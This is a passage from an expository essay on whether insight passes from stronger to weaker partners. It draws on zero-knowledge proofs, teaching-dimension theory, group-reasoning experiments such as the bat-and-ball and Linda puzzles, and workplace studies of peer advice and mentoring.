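The conversation about two different graphs reveals almost nothing, but a dishonest verifier could use it to learn which of the two a third graph matched. She would send the third graph in place of a scrambled copy, and the prover would tell her. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted proofs that would reveal nothing even to a dishonest verifier. They called a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier, once she knew the claim was true, could have produced by herself, in a reasonable time, everything she sees in the conversation.

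Goldreich and colleagues give a simple example, this time for two graphs that are the same. The prover knows how to pair off their dots and wants to convince the verifier that such a pairing exists without showing it to her. It scrambles one of the graphs and sends her the copy. She tosses a coin to decide whether to ask how the copy matches the first graph or the second. An honest prover can answer either question. If the graphs were different, the copy could match at most one of them, so a liar would fail at least half the time. The prover never answers both questions about the same copy, because the two answers together would reveal the pairing.

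The verifier learns nothing from this exchange because she could have forged the record of it herself. She could toss the coin first, scramble the graph it picked, and then write the record as if the scrambled copy had come before the toss. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a verifier who tries to cheat also learns nothing, because a forger can guess what she will ask and discard the attempts where the guess was wrong. This takes two attempts per round on average.

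She was convinced because she saw the prover commit to a copy before she tossed the coin. Someone else who reads the record afterwards can't know that this happened. She is certain, but she can't pass on her certainty, let alone a reason, so she fails the explanation test completely.

Goldreich and colleagues show that the same holds beyond graphs, since any claim with a reasonably short, checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption is possible. They report that others extended the result to everything an interactive proof can establish. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, applied the idea to mathematics. A mathematician could convince her colleagues that a theorem is true, and that she has a proof of it, without telling them anything about how the proof goes.

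"Knowledge" in this technical sense doesn't measure insight, though. Goldwasser and colleagues count only what the verifier could not quickly have worked out for herself. By that standard, a tutor who shows a pupil why the odd numbers add up to squares might give her no knowledge, if she could have found the reason in an afternoon. The definition treats the verifier as if she already knew everything she could quickly work out, but much of good teaching is showing people things they could have worked out themselves.

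### How few examples a teacher needs

In a zero-knowledge proof the stronger party tries to give away as little as possible. The theory of teaching supposes the opposite, a teacher who wants the learner to end up with exactly the rule that the teacher has. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, start from a set of rules that the learner considers possible. Each rule sorts things into those that belong and those that don't. The teacher knows which rule is correct and shows labelled examples until it is the only one left that fits them all. The teaching dimension of the set is the number of examples needed for whichever rule is hardest to teach, assuming that the teacher always chooses the examples as well as possible. In symbols, where C is the set of rules and |T| is the number of examples in a lesson T,

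TD(C) = the maximum, over rules c in C, of the minimum |T| that singles out c.

Suppose the rule is a cut-off somewhere among the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and every number from the cut-off upwards belongs. If the cut-off is 37, the teacher can say that 36 doesn't belong and 37 does. No other cut-off fits, so two examples are enough. (If the cut-off is 1, one will do.)

A learner without a teacher, who can only ask whether particular numbers belong, does best by asking about a number near the middle of the remaining range, because each answer then removes about half of the possibilities. Six answers can distinguish at most 64 cut-offs and seven can distinguish 128, so she may need seven questions. If she instead received random labelled numbers, she would need about 150 on average to see both 36 and 37.

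The teacher's advantage grows with the size of the problem. With a million numbers instead of a hundred, the learner may need 20 questions, but the teacher still needs only two examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1. Finding it to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, about 10 well-chosen questions, or two examples from a teacher.

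Goldman and Kearns also prove that, for any set of rules, the best teacher never needs more examples than the number of questions a learner working alone might need to ask. This is because the teacher can show the learner the same items she would have asked about, with the answers attached.

Sometimes a teacher hardly helps at all. Suppose that either all 100 numbers belong or all but one do. The teacher can reveal an exception with one example, but if there is none, the teacher has to show all 100 numbers, because any number left out might be the exception. Goldman and Kearns admit that the rule that all the numbers belong ought to be easy to teach. It is hard to teach in their model because the learner draws no conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. A pupil who expected the teacher to be helpful would see one number that belongs and infer that there is no exception, since the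 teacher would have shown it. Zhu and colleagues describe later versions of the theory that allow for such learners.

These results barely involve the capability gap between teacher and learner. A teacher who knows the correct rule and the learner's set of possible rules can't get below the teaching dimension by being cleverer. Cleverness does help in finding the shortest lesson, which Goldman and Kearns show can be very hard to compute.

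Knowing the learner matters much more. In one case Zhu and colleagues discuss, a learner has to find the slope of a line through the origin. The correct slope is 1, but she is cautious and always draws her line flatter than the data suggest. If the teacher shows her an accurate point, one across and one up, she settles on a slope of a half. A teacher who knows exactly how cautious she is can show her a false point, one across and two up, and she will settle on 1. A learner twice as cautious would settle on two-thirds after seeing the same false point.

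### Rules the learner cannot represent

All of this assumes that the learner's set contains the correct rule. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) calls this the realizable setting and describes it as typical of the field. Without this assumption, the theory gives a bleak result that takes very little mathematics to prove.

Suppose the learner can think only in cut-offs, and the teacher wants her to learn that the even numbers belong. Examples can only help her choose among the 100 cut-offs, and none of those picks out the even numbers, so no number of examples will teach her the rule. Once the teacher tells her that 2 belongs, 3 doesn't and 4 does, no cut-off fits. Even if she sees all 100 numbers correctly labelled and chooses the cut-off that fits best, she will misclassify at least 49 of them. She can't memorise the labels either, because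 she would then be representing something other than a cut-off.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a subtler version, in which the learner copies an expert's behaviour but cannot see everything the expert sees. In their example, five squares in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 point from left to right. The learner has to keep moving and can perceive only whether she is on the middle square. The expert shows her the best strategy, which is to go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two squares. To her, this looks the same as going to the left-hand end and doing the same there. She may copy the expert faithfully, as far as she can tell, and average −0.75 points a move instead of 0.75.

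The expert would teach better by demonstrating a less rewarding strategy, moving between the middle square and the one to its right. The learner might still pick the mirror image by mistake, but she would then lose only 0.25 a move. So a stronger partner's best performance can be a poor lesson for a learner who lacks the relevant concepts.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger with what they call the teaching risk. It is 0 when nothing that affects the score is hidden from the learner and 1 when everything is. Here it is 1, since the only square she can recognise is worth nothing. More demonstrations will not lower it. Teaching her to also recognise the right-hand square lowers it to about 0.77, and a single new sense that told her how far to the right she was would lower it to 0. Haug and colleagues therefore propose that the teacher devote some of its effort to teaching the learner to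 perceive new features, and they prove that a learner who imitates the expert well will do nearly as well as the expert once the risk is low enough.

This is a precise version of the philosophers' worry about closed-off concepts. The barrier is absolute for a learner whose concepts are fixed, but one who can acquire new concepts may overcome it after a single good lesson, provided the lesson offers something other than more examples.

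### What the models assume

These theorems also assume that learners never make mistakes, which no person can guarantee, but checking does not depend on that assumption. Suppose the verifier comparing two graphs spoils one round in fifty by miscopying a line. Over 20 rounds, she would reject an honest prover about a third of the time. If she instead required at least 18 correct answers out of 20, an honest prover would pass more than 99 per cent of the time, and a lying one would pass about once in 5,000 attempts.

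Mistakes do more damage in teaching. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, point out that a learner who crosses off rules one at a time can lose the correct one for good through a single mistake. They suggest that teachers choose examples that are easy to check. Suppose the rule is "numbers ending in 7" and the learner suspects it might be "prime numbers". Showing her that 27 belongs should rule out the primes, but people sometimes think 27 is prime. It is safer to show her that 13 doesn't belong.

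They tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, by asking it which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides a given number. The model was wrong less than 10 per cent of the time on numbers for which it had rarely made mistakes in separate divisibility checks. On other numbers, its error rate was often above 50 per cent and sometimes 100 per cent. They chose a weak model because stronger ones rarely make mistakes on such simple arithmetic. The experiment supports the advice about choosing examples, but it can't show how often people make mistakes or on what.

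Telle and colleagues also distinguish a learner who can name the correct rule from one who can reliably apply it herself. Someone might know that the rule is "multiples of 17" and still misjudge whether 731 fits it.

A bigger difficulty is that the theorems only apply to problems that are fully specified in advance. The question of whether two graphs match has an exact meaning, and the verifier can easily make up new test cases. Most people who consult a stronger partner want to know things like whether a treatment will work or a plan is sensible, and nobody has found a way to turn such questions into a sum that can be checked at random points. The theorems do not show that a person can safely rely on a more capable adviser for these questions.

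No one has written down the set of concepts a human learner can form, or the order in which she will consider them. Zhu and colleagues say that applying the theory to education requires an accurate model of how students learn each task, and that the usual models put no limit on a student's memory or computing power. The impossibility result therefore doesn't identify anything that people can't learn, since people pick up new concepts all the time, sometimes in the middle of a lesson. The encouraging results are just as hard to apply to people. A person who hears only that 36 doesn't belong and 37 does might reasonably conclude that the rule is odd numbers, or primes. Somebody needs to tell her that the rule is a cut-off, which the learner in the theory already knows before the lesson begins.

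## Laboratory experiments on people learning from people

Psychologists can study how insights pass between people by choosing a problem with a definite answer, finding someone who has solved it, and seeing whether others learn the solution from that person. Most of these problems require only ideas that every adult already has. Learners therefore don't face the worst obstacle in the theory of teaching, a rule they cannot represent, so the experiments show roughly how well transfer works under good conditions.

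### The bat and the ball

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. What does the ball cost?

The psychologist Shane Frederick's 2005 Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three short questions with tempting wrong answers. This puzzle is one of the three. Most people say ten cents, and most of them are very sure of it. The right answer is five cents, because a ten-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

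Groups do much better than individuals on puzzles like this. Someone who has the answer may persuade the others with a good argument, or the group may follow whoever sounds most certain. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to find out which in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered Frederick's three questions. After each one, the experimenter showed them a printed justification from an earlier participant. One argument for the right answer was that a ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 differ by a dollar and add up to $1.10. One for the wrong answer was that the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, which leaves 10 cents for the ball.

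Over the three questions, students who had answered wrongly saw an argument for the right answer 40 times and switched to that answer 18 times. Students who had answered correctly saw an argument for the wrong answer 35 times and never switched. The writers' confidence can't explain the difference, because the printed arguments didn't show it.

The winning argument only checks the answer, though, and doesn't show how to find it. A fuller explanation is that without the extra dollar, the bat and the ball would cost the same, so the ball costs half of the remaining ten cents. Someone who understands this can immediately work out that if a racket and a shuttlecock cost $2.30 together and the racket costs $2 more, the shuttlecock costs 15 cents, but someone who has only checked that 5 cents works may have to start again. The first experiment didn't include a new problem, so on its own it shows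 only that people do better while the argument is in front of them.

### Whether the reason gets across

For their next experiment, Trouche and his colleagues asked 215 people online to justify their answers to a different puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, since they don't know whether Linda is married.

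Only 19 people gave the right answer with a proper reason, and none changed their minds after reading an argument against it. Another 166 gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason. After reading one argument for the right answer, 65 of them (39 per cent) switched, and 62 of the 65 could then justify the new answer correctly. People who had been more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to give it up, and those who had rated their own reason most highly were more likely to switch (46 per cent against 30).

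Some people might have switched because the argument sounded clever. Trouche and colleagues tested this by changing the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which can't be determined. They then showed people the same arguments as before. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded, so readers were evidently following the logic.

These readers could state the reason, but they did so moments after reading it, so they pass only a mild version of the explanation test. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers also tried a new problem, but nearly everyone who had solved the original puzzle unaided failed it. The new problem was too hard for a learner's failure to be very informative.

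### Solving together, then alone

A third experiment used a better new problem. Ninety-eight students at the University of Neuchâtel tried the puzzle about Linda alone, discussed it in groups of three to five, and then worked alone on two new puzzles. One had the same structure as the original. The correct answer to the other was that it could not be determined, so anyone who had only learned to answer yes would get it wrong.

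Of the 87 students in the analysis, 19 solved the original puzzle alone, and 55 had the right answer after the discussion. All 11 groups in which somebody started with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them somebody else was more confident. The researchers had excluded one group that reasonably argued that a widower is neither married nor unmarried. Three other groups worked out the answer together although no member had it at the start.

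Afterwards 34 students, or 39 per cent, solved both new puzzles alone, compared with the 22 per cent who had solved the original before the discussion. Of the 55 students who ended the discussion with the right answer, 31 solved both new puzzles. Those 55 include 19 who had been right from the start, so at least 12 of the 36 (a third) who switched to the right answer solved the new puzzles. The experiment had no group of students who tried the puzzle twice alone, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

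A decoding game measures more cleanly how much of a gain people keep. Ten letters stand for ten numbers, and players work out which is which. They propose a sum in letters, and the experimenter gives the result in letters. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) found that groups of three or more needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone. The groups also proposed more complex equations.

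Laughlin, Carey and Kerr (2008), in *Group-to-Individual Problem-Solving Transfer*, had people solve four of these problems in a row. Some worked in groups of three throughout, some worked alone throughout, and the others switched from a group to working alone after one, two or three problems. People who had been in a group did better alone than people who had always worked alone, and one problem in a group was enough to produce the benefit. Former group members working alone did as well as groups on the second and third problems, but worse than groups on the fourth. The study meets the retained-gain test, but the problems were all of one kind.

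The gain can also be a useful fact rather than an insight. Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *How Much Group is Necessary?*, studied estimates of quantities, where nobody can prove an answer. One group session was again enough for a lasting improvement. People mainly learned what range of values was plausible. Someone might learn, for example, that New York can't have 200 million inhabitants because the whole United States has about 320 million. Stern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals. The weaker members of each group improved, while the best stayed at the same level. The weaker members had evidently learned a useful benchmark from the stronger ones, but a benchmark is a fact that people can use without understanding much.

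A partner doesn't have to be stronger to help someone learn. Faculty Focus summarises a study by Cooper and colleagues (2008) that followed 713 students through more than 100,000 attempts at a problem. Working in groups improved the students' problem solving, and they kept the improvement afterwards. Students of middling ability improved even when their partners were weaker, perhaps because they had to explain themselves. Experiments that attribute a gain to a strong partner should therefore include a comparison with an equal or weaker one, but few do.

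### When arguments fail

Trouche and his colleagues also worked with 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten, with less consistent results. On two of three arithmetic puzzles, a child who had the right answer nearly always convinced her group. The third puzzle, about a stamp collector's dealings, can be solved by adding and subtracting the payments in turn. Thirteen groups included a child who had done this correctly, but only eight of them adopted her answer. Confident children with the wrong answer often persuaded the rest, as adults had in an older experiment with a similar puzzle about a horse trader. The researchers suggest that a child who understands the sums may still find it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

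In a 1993 experiment by Levin and Druyan, discussion made children's answers to a physics problem worse. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, the rate at which something turns. The thirteen-year-olds had presumably never met this distinction. Without it, the wrong answer was more sensible, and the children who defended it probably had better arguments. Good arguments work when listeners already have the concepts, as Vygotsky might have predicted.

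Stern and his colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Laughlin, call the general condition demonstrability, meaning that the person with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to show the others that it is right. The answer to the bat-and-ball problem can be shown in one sentence, but many insights that people would like to get from an expert are much harder to show.

### Passing an argument along

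Someone who has absorbed an insight from another person should be able to pass it on to a third. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, first tested this with 226 students in classes of about 19. Each student worked alone on the bat-and-ball and Linda problems. Then half the classes could talk to their neighbours, while the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence.

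Right answers spread quickly in classes where students could talk to each other, even in one where only two of the 14 students started with the right answer. Students who could look but not talk improved no faster than they had when working alone. In one class that could talk, nobody had the right answer when the discussion began, and nobody found it.

The researchers then built chains online. They gave each person an argument for the right answer to the Linda puzzle, asked them to write their own, and passed on only complete and correct arguments to the next people. After eight generations, the arguments were as convincing as at the start. This shows that people who understood an argument could write an equally good one, but the result needs some caution because an unsupervised chain would also have carried the muddled arguments.

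A follow-up made it clearer that many of the writers had not just memorised what they read. Some people received only a fragment of an argument, such as a remark that the answer would be the same whatever Linda's marital status. Of these, 22 per cent were convinced, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw a full argument. But of the 26 people whom the fragment convinced, 18 wrote out a complete argument of their own. They had supplied the missing steps themselves, much as constructivists say learners must, although the fragment helped by showing them where to look.

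Hearing that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered yes changed nobody's mind, but when the experimenters announced that yes was correct, 39 per cent of those who had been wrong accepted it. When the experimenters added an argument, 78 per cent did. Of the 22 people who accepted the answer without an argument, 7 could give a complete reason for it, which is more than a strict pessimist about testimony might expect. Of the 40 who accepted it after also seeing the argument, 25 could.

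The other two-thirds had very little to pass on. Claidière and colleagues showed 35 people who had started out wrong three of the faulty reasons that others had invented for the announced answer. Only one ended up with both the right answer and the right reason. Another 28 people read an argument, attributed to another participant, that the answer was right because the experimenters had said so. Four changed their minds, and none could explain why the answer was right. People also seem reluctant to repeat such arguments. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, Mercier and colleagues (2019) gave participants in the United States and Japan good evidence that they should defer to an expert on a perceptual task. Most adopted the expert's answer, but only a minority of those who did mentioned the expertise when they passed the answer on.

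A single argument still often fails. In the follow-up with fragments, only 33 per cent of the people who started out wrong and saw a complete argument both switched to the right answer and could explain it. Claidière and his colleagues modelled a population in which a tenth of each generation finds the answer unaided and the rest hear arguments from the generation before. If each person hears just one argument, only slightly more than half the population gets the right answer, even when the argument works 90 per cent of the time. If it works 33 per cent of the time, about 14 per cent do, hardly more than with no arguments at all. In the model, hearing arguments from several people makes up for many of these failures. With three or four arguments each, about half the population gets the right answer even when a correct argument works on only 50 per cent of those who hear it.

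### Sorting pictures and rolling wheels

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, studied something closer to a skill. Each of their 3,450 participants saw a row of six pictures with a hidden correct order. Participants could compare any two pictures, which swapped places if they were in the wrong order. They earned more if they needed fewer comparisons.

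Many people settled on what computer scientists call selection sort. They compared the first position with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on through all 15 pairs. This always works and is easy to remember. Gnome sort is better but harder. The player compares neighbours, and whenever two pictures swap, she follows the moved picture back along the row until it stops swapping, then returns to where she left off. Gnome sort takes only five comparisons if the pictures are already in order, but it requires the player to keep track of her place and decide each step from the result of the last.

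The researchers organised the participants into 20 populations of 12 generations. People chose whom to learn from in the previous generation, but only those in half the populations could see how well its members had scored. Every learner got a written description and a demonstration, sorted new sets of pictures without help, and then described and demonstrated her own method for the next generation.

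People with nobody to learn from averaged 0.33 on a scale where 1 is the theoretical maximum. Those who chose whom to learn from without seeing scores averaged 0.40, and those who could see the scores averaged 0.49. By the last two generations, more than half the people in the populations with visible scores used gnome sort. Selection sort became dominant in nearly all the other populations because people passed it on more reliably.

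This experiment comes close to meeting the strict version of the explanation test, since it checks what the next person can do. It also meets the test of retained gain, although in a separate experiment, people who practised alone for four times as many rounds beat those who had learned from a blindly chosen predecessor. They still did worse than people who had picked a good one. The new sets of pictures were new cases of the same task, so nobody knows whether a player who had learned gnome sort would think to use it to sort a shelf of books.

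Of the best players, 85 per cent had learned from a high scorer. But 65 per cent of the people who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. Thompson and colleagues found that demonstrations helped preserve the harder methods more than written descriptions did. The populations improved partly because good methods had many chances to catch on, so improvement did not require most individual learners to succeed.

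A population can also get better at something that nobody in it understands. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex and colleagues gave people a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. Participants worked in chains of five, with a few attempts each, and each person saw the previous person's last settings and the resulting speeds.

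The wheel gathers speed more easily when its weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start if its balance is slightly off in the right direction. The wheels became faster along the chains of participants, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. They had copied good settings, adjusted them and kept whatever worked.

In some chains, people could also write down a theory for their successor. The theories didn't make the wheels faster or improve people's understanding overall. Most covered only one of the two principles, and people who received such a theory concentrated on that principle and learned less about the other. A partial explanation can therefore be worse than none for learners who would otherwise have explored on their own.

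A fast wheel can come from insight or from copying, so its speed alone doesn't show that the person who built it understood why it works. The same caution applies to other experiments on chains, including later ones that start with a machine's strategy. Gnome sort is different because it is itself a method, so anyone who uses it has acquired what matters.

### Experts as teachers

In these experiments, the stronger partner is usually another participant who happened to do well. Real experts have the further problem of finding it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, which is often called the curse of expertise.

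In 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out well-known songs on a table for listeners to identify. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but they recognised only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and couldn't easily set it aside. *The Curse of Expertise* (Hinds, 1999) similarly found that experienced mobile phone users underestimated how long beginners would take to complete practical tasks on the phones. People with moderate experience made better predictions.

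Experts also leave things out without noticing. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway, then interviewed them to reconstruct everything they did. The surgeons had omitted about half of the actions and nearly three-quarters of the decisions from their teaching. These figures are rough, since there were only three surgeons, but they show why watching and listening to an expert may not be enough, as she can perform a step for years without having to put it into words.

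In *Bothered by Abstraction* (2001), Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer had experts and beginners teach novices to wire up electronic circuits. The experts said more about general principles and less about which wire goes where. Novices taught by beginners did better on the task they had been taught, but those taught by experts did better on a different circuit task.

This is one of the few experiments in which retained gain and performance on a new problem favored different teachers. People taught by beginners did better on the original circuit, but people taught by experts were better prepared to build other circuits. Testing only the original task would have led to the wrong conclusion about which teachers passed on more insight.

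People asking for advice tend to look for the best performer. Levari and colleagues, in *Tips From the Top* (2022), examined this habit with a game in which players make words from a set of letters. Players wrote advice, which new players then used. The advice helped, but advice from the top performers helped no more than anyone else's, even though the new players thought it was better. They seem to have thought so because the top performers gave more of it.

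A word game may be an unfair test for experts, since much of the skill probably comes from a large vocabulary, which tips can't supply. In the picture-sorting task, by contrast, the best players had a method that others could see. A top performer is likely to be worth learning from if her skill comes from something she can show others.

### Human tutors

Tutors can see where a learner goes wrong and respond, which a printed argument can't do. In 1984 Benjamin Bloom reported that tutored students scored about two standard deviations above students in an ordinary class, which would put the average tutored student ahead of about 98 per cent of the class. In a 2011 review of tutoring experiments, VanLehn found a much smaller effect of 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring. That is still large for education, and would put the average tutored student ahead of nearly 79 per cent of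 untutored students. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring programmes for schoolchildren and found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 64 per cent. These trials took place in ordinary schools and often used broader tests, which probably explains much of the difference.

VanLehn also looked at why tutoring works. He thought that tutors help mainly by keeping students working through the reasoning when they would otherwise get stuck or give up. He found little support for the idea that good tutors work by diagnosing exactly what a pupil has misunderstood and providing the right explanation. Human tutors seldom make such detailed diagnoses. Computer tutors, written for particular school subjects long before chatbots, did about as well as human tutors when they gave feedback and hints on each step of a problem, with an effect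 of 0.76.

In *Learning from Human Tutoring* (2001), Chi and colleagues asked some tutors not to explain anything, and only to prompt their pupils with questions and encouragement. These pupils learned about as much as those whose tutors had explained freely. Since withholding explanations made so little difference, the benefits of tutoring can't come only from the tutor passing on their own insight. However, the pupils also had a textbook passage that contained the ideas. A tutor who only asks questions would presumably be much less useful to a pupil whose text left out the crucial idea.

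### The feeling of having understood

Learners are poor judges of whether they have understood an insight. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a detailed explanation of how the devices work. Most people lowered their ratings afterwards, and the researchers called their earlier overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

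Easy access to other people's knowledge can strengthen the same illusion. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil had some participants look up the answers to questions on the internet while others worked without it. They then asked everyone how well they could explain the answers to unrelated questions. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. The researchers concluded that people partly confuse what they can find with what they know.

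Sloman and Rabb (2016) found that being told scientists understand something can make people feel they understand it better themselves, even if they look nothing up. They described invented natural phenomena and told some participants that scientists fully understood them. These participants rated their own understanding slightly higher than other participants rated theirs, although the text contained no explanation. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the scientists' explanation was secret.

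Demonstrations create a similar risk. In *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), Kardas and O'Brien showed people videos of skills such as pulling a cloth from under a set table. Watching a video many times made people more confident that they could perform the skill themselves, but it didn't improve their performance when they attempted such skills. The participants who learned to sort pictures also relied on demonstrations, but they then practised and saw their scores immediately.

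These experiments show that a learner's claim to understand something is weak evidence that she does, particularly if she can still get help when she makes it.

### Partners who are far ahead

These experiments don't give a simple rule about how the capability gap affects learning. Among the ten-year-olds who did the arithmetic puzzles, some heard the solution from an adult experimenter and others had a classmate in their group who knew it. Depending on the puzzle, 55 to 57 per cent of the children taught by the adult later solved new versions, compared with 44 to 63 per cent of those grouped with a knowledgeable classmate. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The adult was far more capable in general, but adult and classmate were explaining the same short piece of arithmetic, so the adult had no use for the extra ability.

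A larger gap seems to help when the stronger partner has a better method to offer, as with the high scorers in the sorting game, or can tell the learner which principles matter, as with the circuits. Nickow and his colleagues also found that teachers and other trained tutors were more effective than volunteers and parents. But a larger gap hurts when the expert skips steps or gives explanations the learner can't follow. Occasionally the weaker partner helps the stronger. In *When two heads are better than one expert*, Wiley and Jolly paired knowledgeable people with novices on a word-association task, and the pairs solved more problems than one would expect from either kind of person working alone. The study measured how the pairs performed together, so we don't know what either partner retained.

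The gaps in ability in these experiments are small compared with the gap between a chess amateur and a chess program, and the lessons are short. An argument about Linda takes less than a minute to read, and the classroom discussions lasted less than half an hour. Short tasks probably make transfer look easier than it is, because the researchers chose insights that fit into a sentence or two and need no new concepts. They may also make people look like slower learners than they are, because someone who fails after one demonstration might succeed after a month of practice. Field studies of people who work beside stronger colleagues can follow them for much longer. Even so, gnome sort takes only a few sentences to describe and participants had just six pictures to sort, yet most of those who learned from a high scorer did not reach a high score themselves.

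## Scientists and workers beside stronger colleagues

People who work beside a stronger colleague for months or years have far more time to absorb an insight than students who read a single argument. But they also have more reasons to improve that are unrelated to insight. Mas and Moretti (2009) found that slow supermarket cashiers worked harder when a fast colleague was on the same shift and could see them. Strong colleagues may also bring money, equipment or a famous name. Able people also tend to seek each other out, so those with the best colleagues might have done well anywhere. Field experiments that pair people at random handle these problems best.

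### Sales agents who compared notes

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, ran such an experiment at an American call centre that sold television, phone and internet packages. The phone system gave each call to whichever agent was free, so agents selling the same products got equally promising customers. Even so, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48 per cent more revenue per call than one at the 25th. The best agents knew, for example, which products to bundle and what to offer a caller who didn't qualify for a deal.

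For four weeks in 2017, the researchers gave each of 653 agents a randomly chosen partner, and they divided the pairs into four groups:

- Agents in the first group met their partners early in the week, talked through their difficult calls and wrote down one piece of the partner's advice. If they handed in their worksheets, they got a free lunch together.
- Pairs in the second group competed for weekly prizes worth about $50, which went to the pairs whose sales per call had risen most.
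- The third group had both the meetings and the prizes.
- The fourth had partners and saw their joint scores on screens around the office, but had neither meetings nor prizes.

Another 83 agents, in an office 600 miles away, didn't know about the experiment.

During the four weeks, the meetings raised revenue per call by 24 per cent and the prizes by 13 per cent. Over the next 20 weeks, the agents who had held meetings sold about a fifth more than the agents who had neither meetings nor prizes. The agents who had only competed for prizes lost their advantage immediately. This is good evidence that the meetings taught people something, because extra effort for a prize should stop when the prizes end. Being watched can't explain the gain either, since the agents who had only partners and public scores did no better than those in the distant office. The journal version of *Workplace Knowledge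 Flows* reports the result more cautiously, as a gain of more than 15 per cent that lasted at least 20 weeks.

Agents gained most from strong partners. Before the experiment, below-average sellers in the groups with meetings had brought in about $43 a call, and above-average sellers about $70. After the meetings ended, weak sellers who had been paired with strong ones made about $22 more per call, which closed 82 per cent of the gap. Those paired with another weak seller made about $8 more. Strong sellers also gained about $8 from each other, and neither gained nor lost measurably from a weak partner. (Support-desk workers who learned from an AI assistant show a similar pattern, with the least skilled gaining most.)

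About four in five pieces of advice recorded on the worksheets contained something specific about selling, such as quoting the full price before mentioning the sign-up special, or holding back discounts until the caller has explained what she needs. Most of the rest was encouragement, such as "stay positive". Agents who wrote down specific advice kept larger gains than those who wrote down only encouragement. Sandvik and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the advice caused the difference, since agents who record useful advice may differ in other ways.

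The agents clearly pass the test of retained gain, with one reservation. Managers believed that many of them kept asking their former partners for help after the meetings stopped, so part of the 20-week gain may be assisted performance. How much insight they acquired is less clear, because an agent can quote the higher price first without knowing why it works. Callers differ, so agents need some judgement to know when a tip applies, but nobody tested them on an unfamiliar kind of selling.

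### Who asks for help

The agents could already have asked stronger colleagues for advice. In a survey, 93 per cent could name three of the best sellers in their own division and office. The agents also expected advice from such people to raise their pay, and the researchers estimate that not seeking it had been costing them $35 to $43 a week in commission. They seem to have held back mainly for social reasons. One agent said she would never have had the courage to approach the skilled colleague who became her partner.

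The same economists later tested mentoring for newly hired sales agents in *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* (2025). In some training classes, they randomly chose recruits to have an experienced agent as a mentor, without asking whether they wanted one. In others, they randomly chose only from recruits who had volunteered. Mentors and recruits were supposed to meet for half an hour a week for four weeks.

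In the classes with no choice, mentored recruits brought in 19 per cent more revenue a day than their unmentored classmates over their first two months. About 45 per cent of the benefit lasted through the first six months. Among the volunteers, having a mentor made no difference.

The 17 per cent of recruits who declined mentoring brought in 23 to 30 per cent less in sales than volunteers who didn't get a mentor. In the classes where recruits had no choice, those who most resembled the refusers gained most from mentoring. A firm that compared its mentored volunteers with the refusers would have found a large difference in sales and might have credited the mentors, even though mentoring had not raised the volunteers' sales. Such comparisons are very common in mentoring research because people usually choose whether to have a mentor and often choose which one.

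These figures are less certain than they look. In an earlier draft, *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2021) estimated that more than 80 per cent of the benefit lasted six months. They also thought the programme had failed among volunteers mainly because the people who would have gained most had not signed up. In the published version, this explains only about a third of the difference. The researchers suspect that recruits took the compulsory programme more seriously, since they were more likely to meet their mentors. The early gain from compulsory mentoring hardly changed between the two versions, so it is probably more reliable than any estimate of how much of it lasted.

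### Teachers paired by skill

Teaching is harder than sales to put into a few tips. *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work* (Papay, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) studied teachers at 14 schools in Tennessee, where principals or their deputies watch every teacher's lessons and score 19 skills, such as asking questions and managing pupils' behaviour. A computer program matched teachers who had scored poorly in some skills with colleagues at the same school who had scored well in those skills. In seven schools chosen at random, the principal asked each pair to work together for the year, watching each other teach and discussing how to improve. The principals of the other seven schools did not receive the lists of matched teachers.

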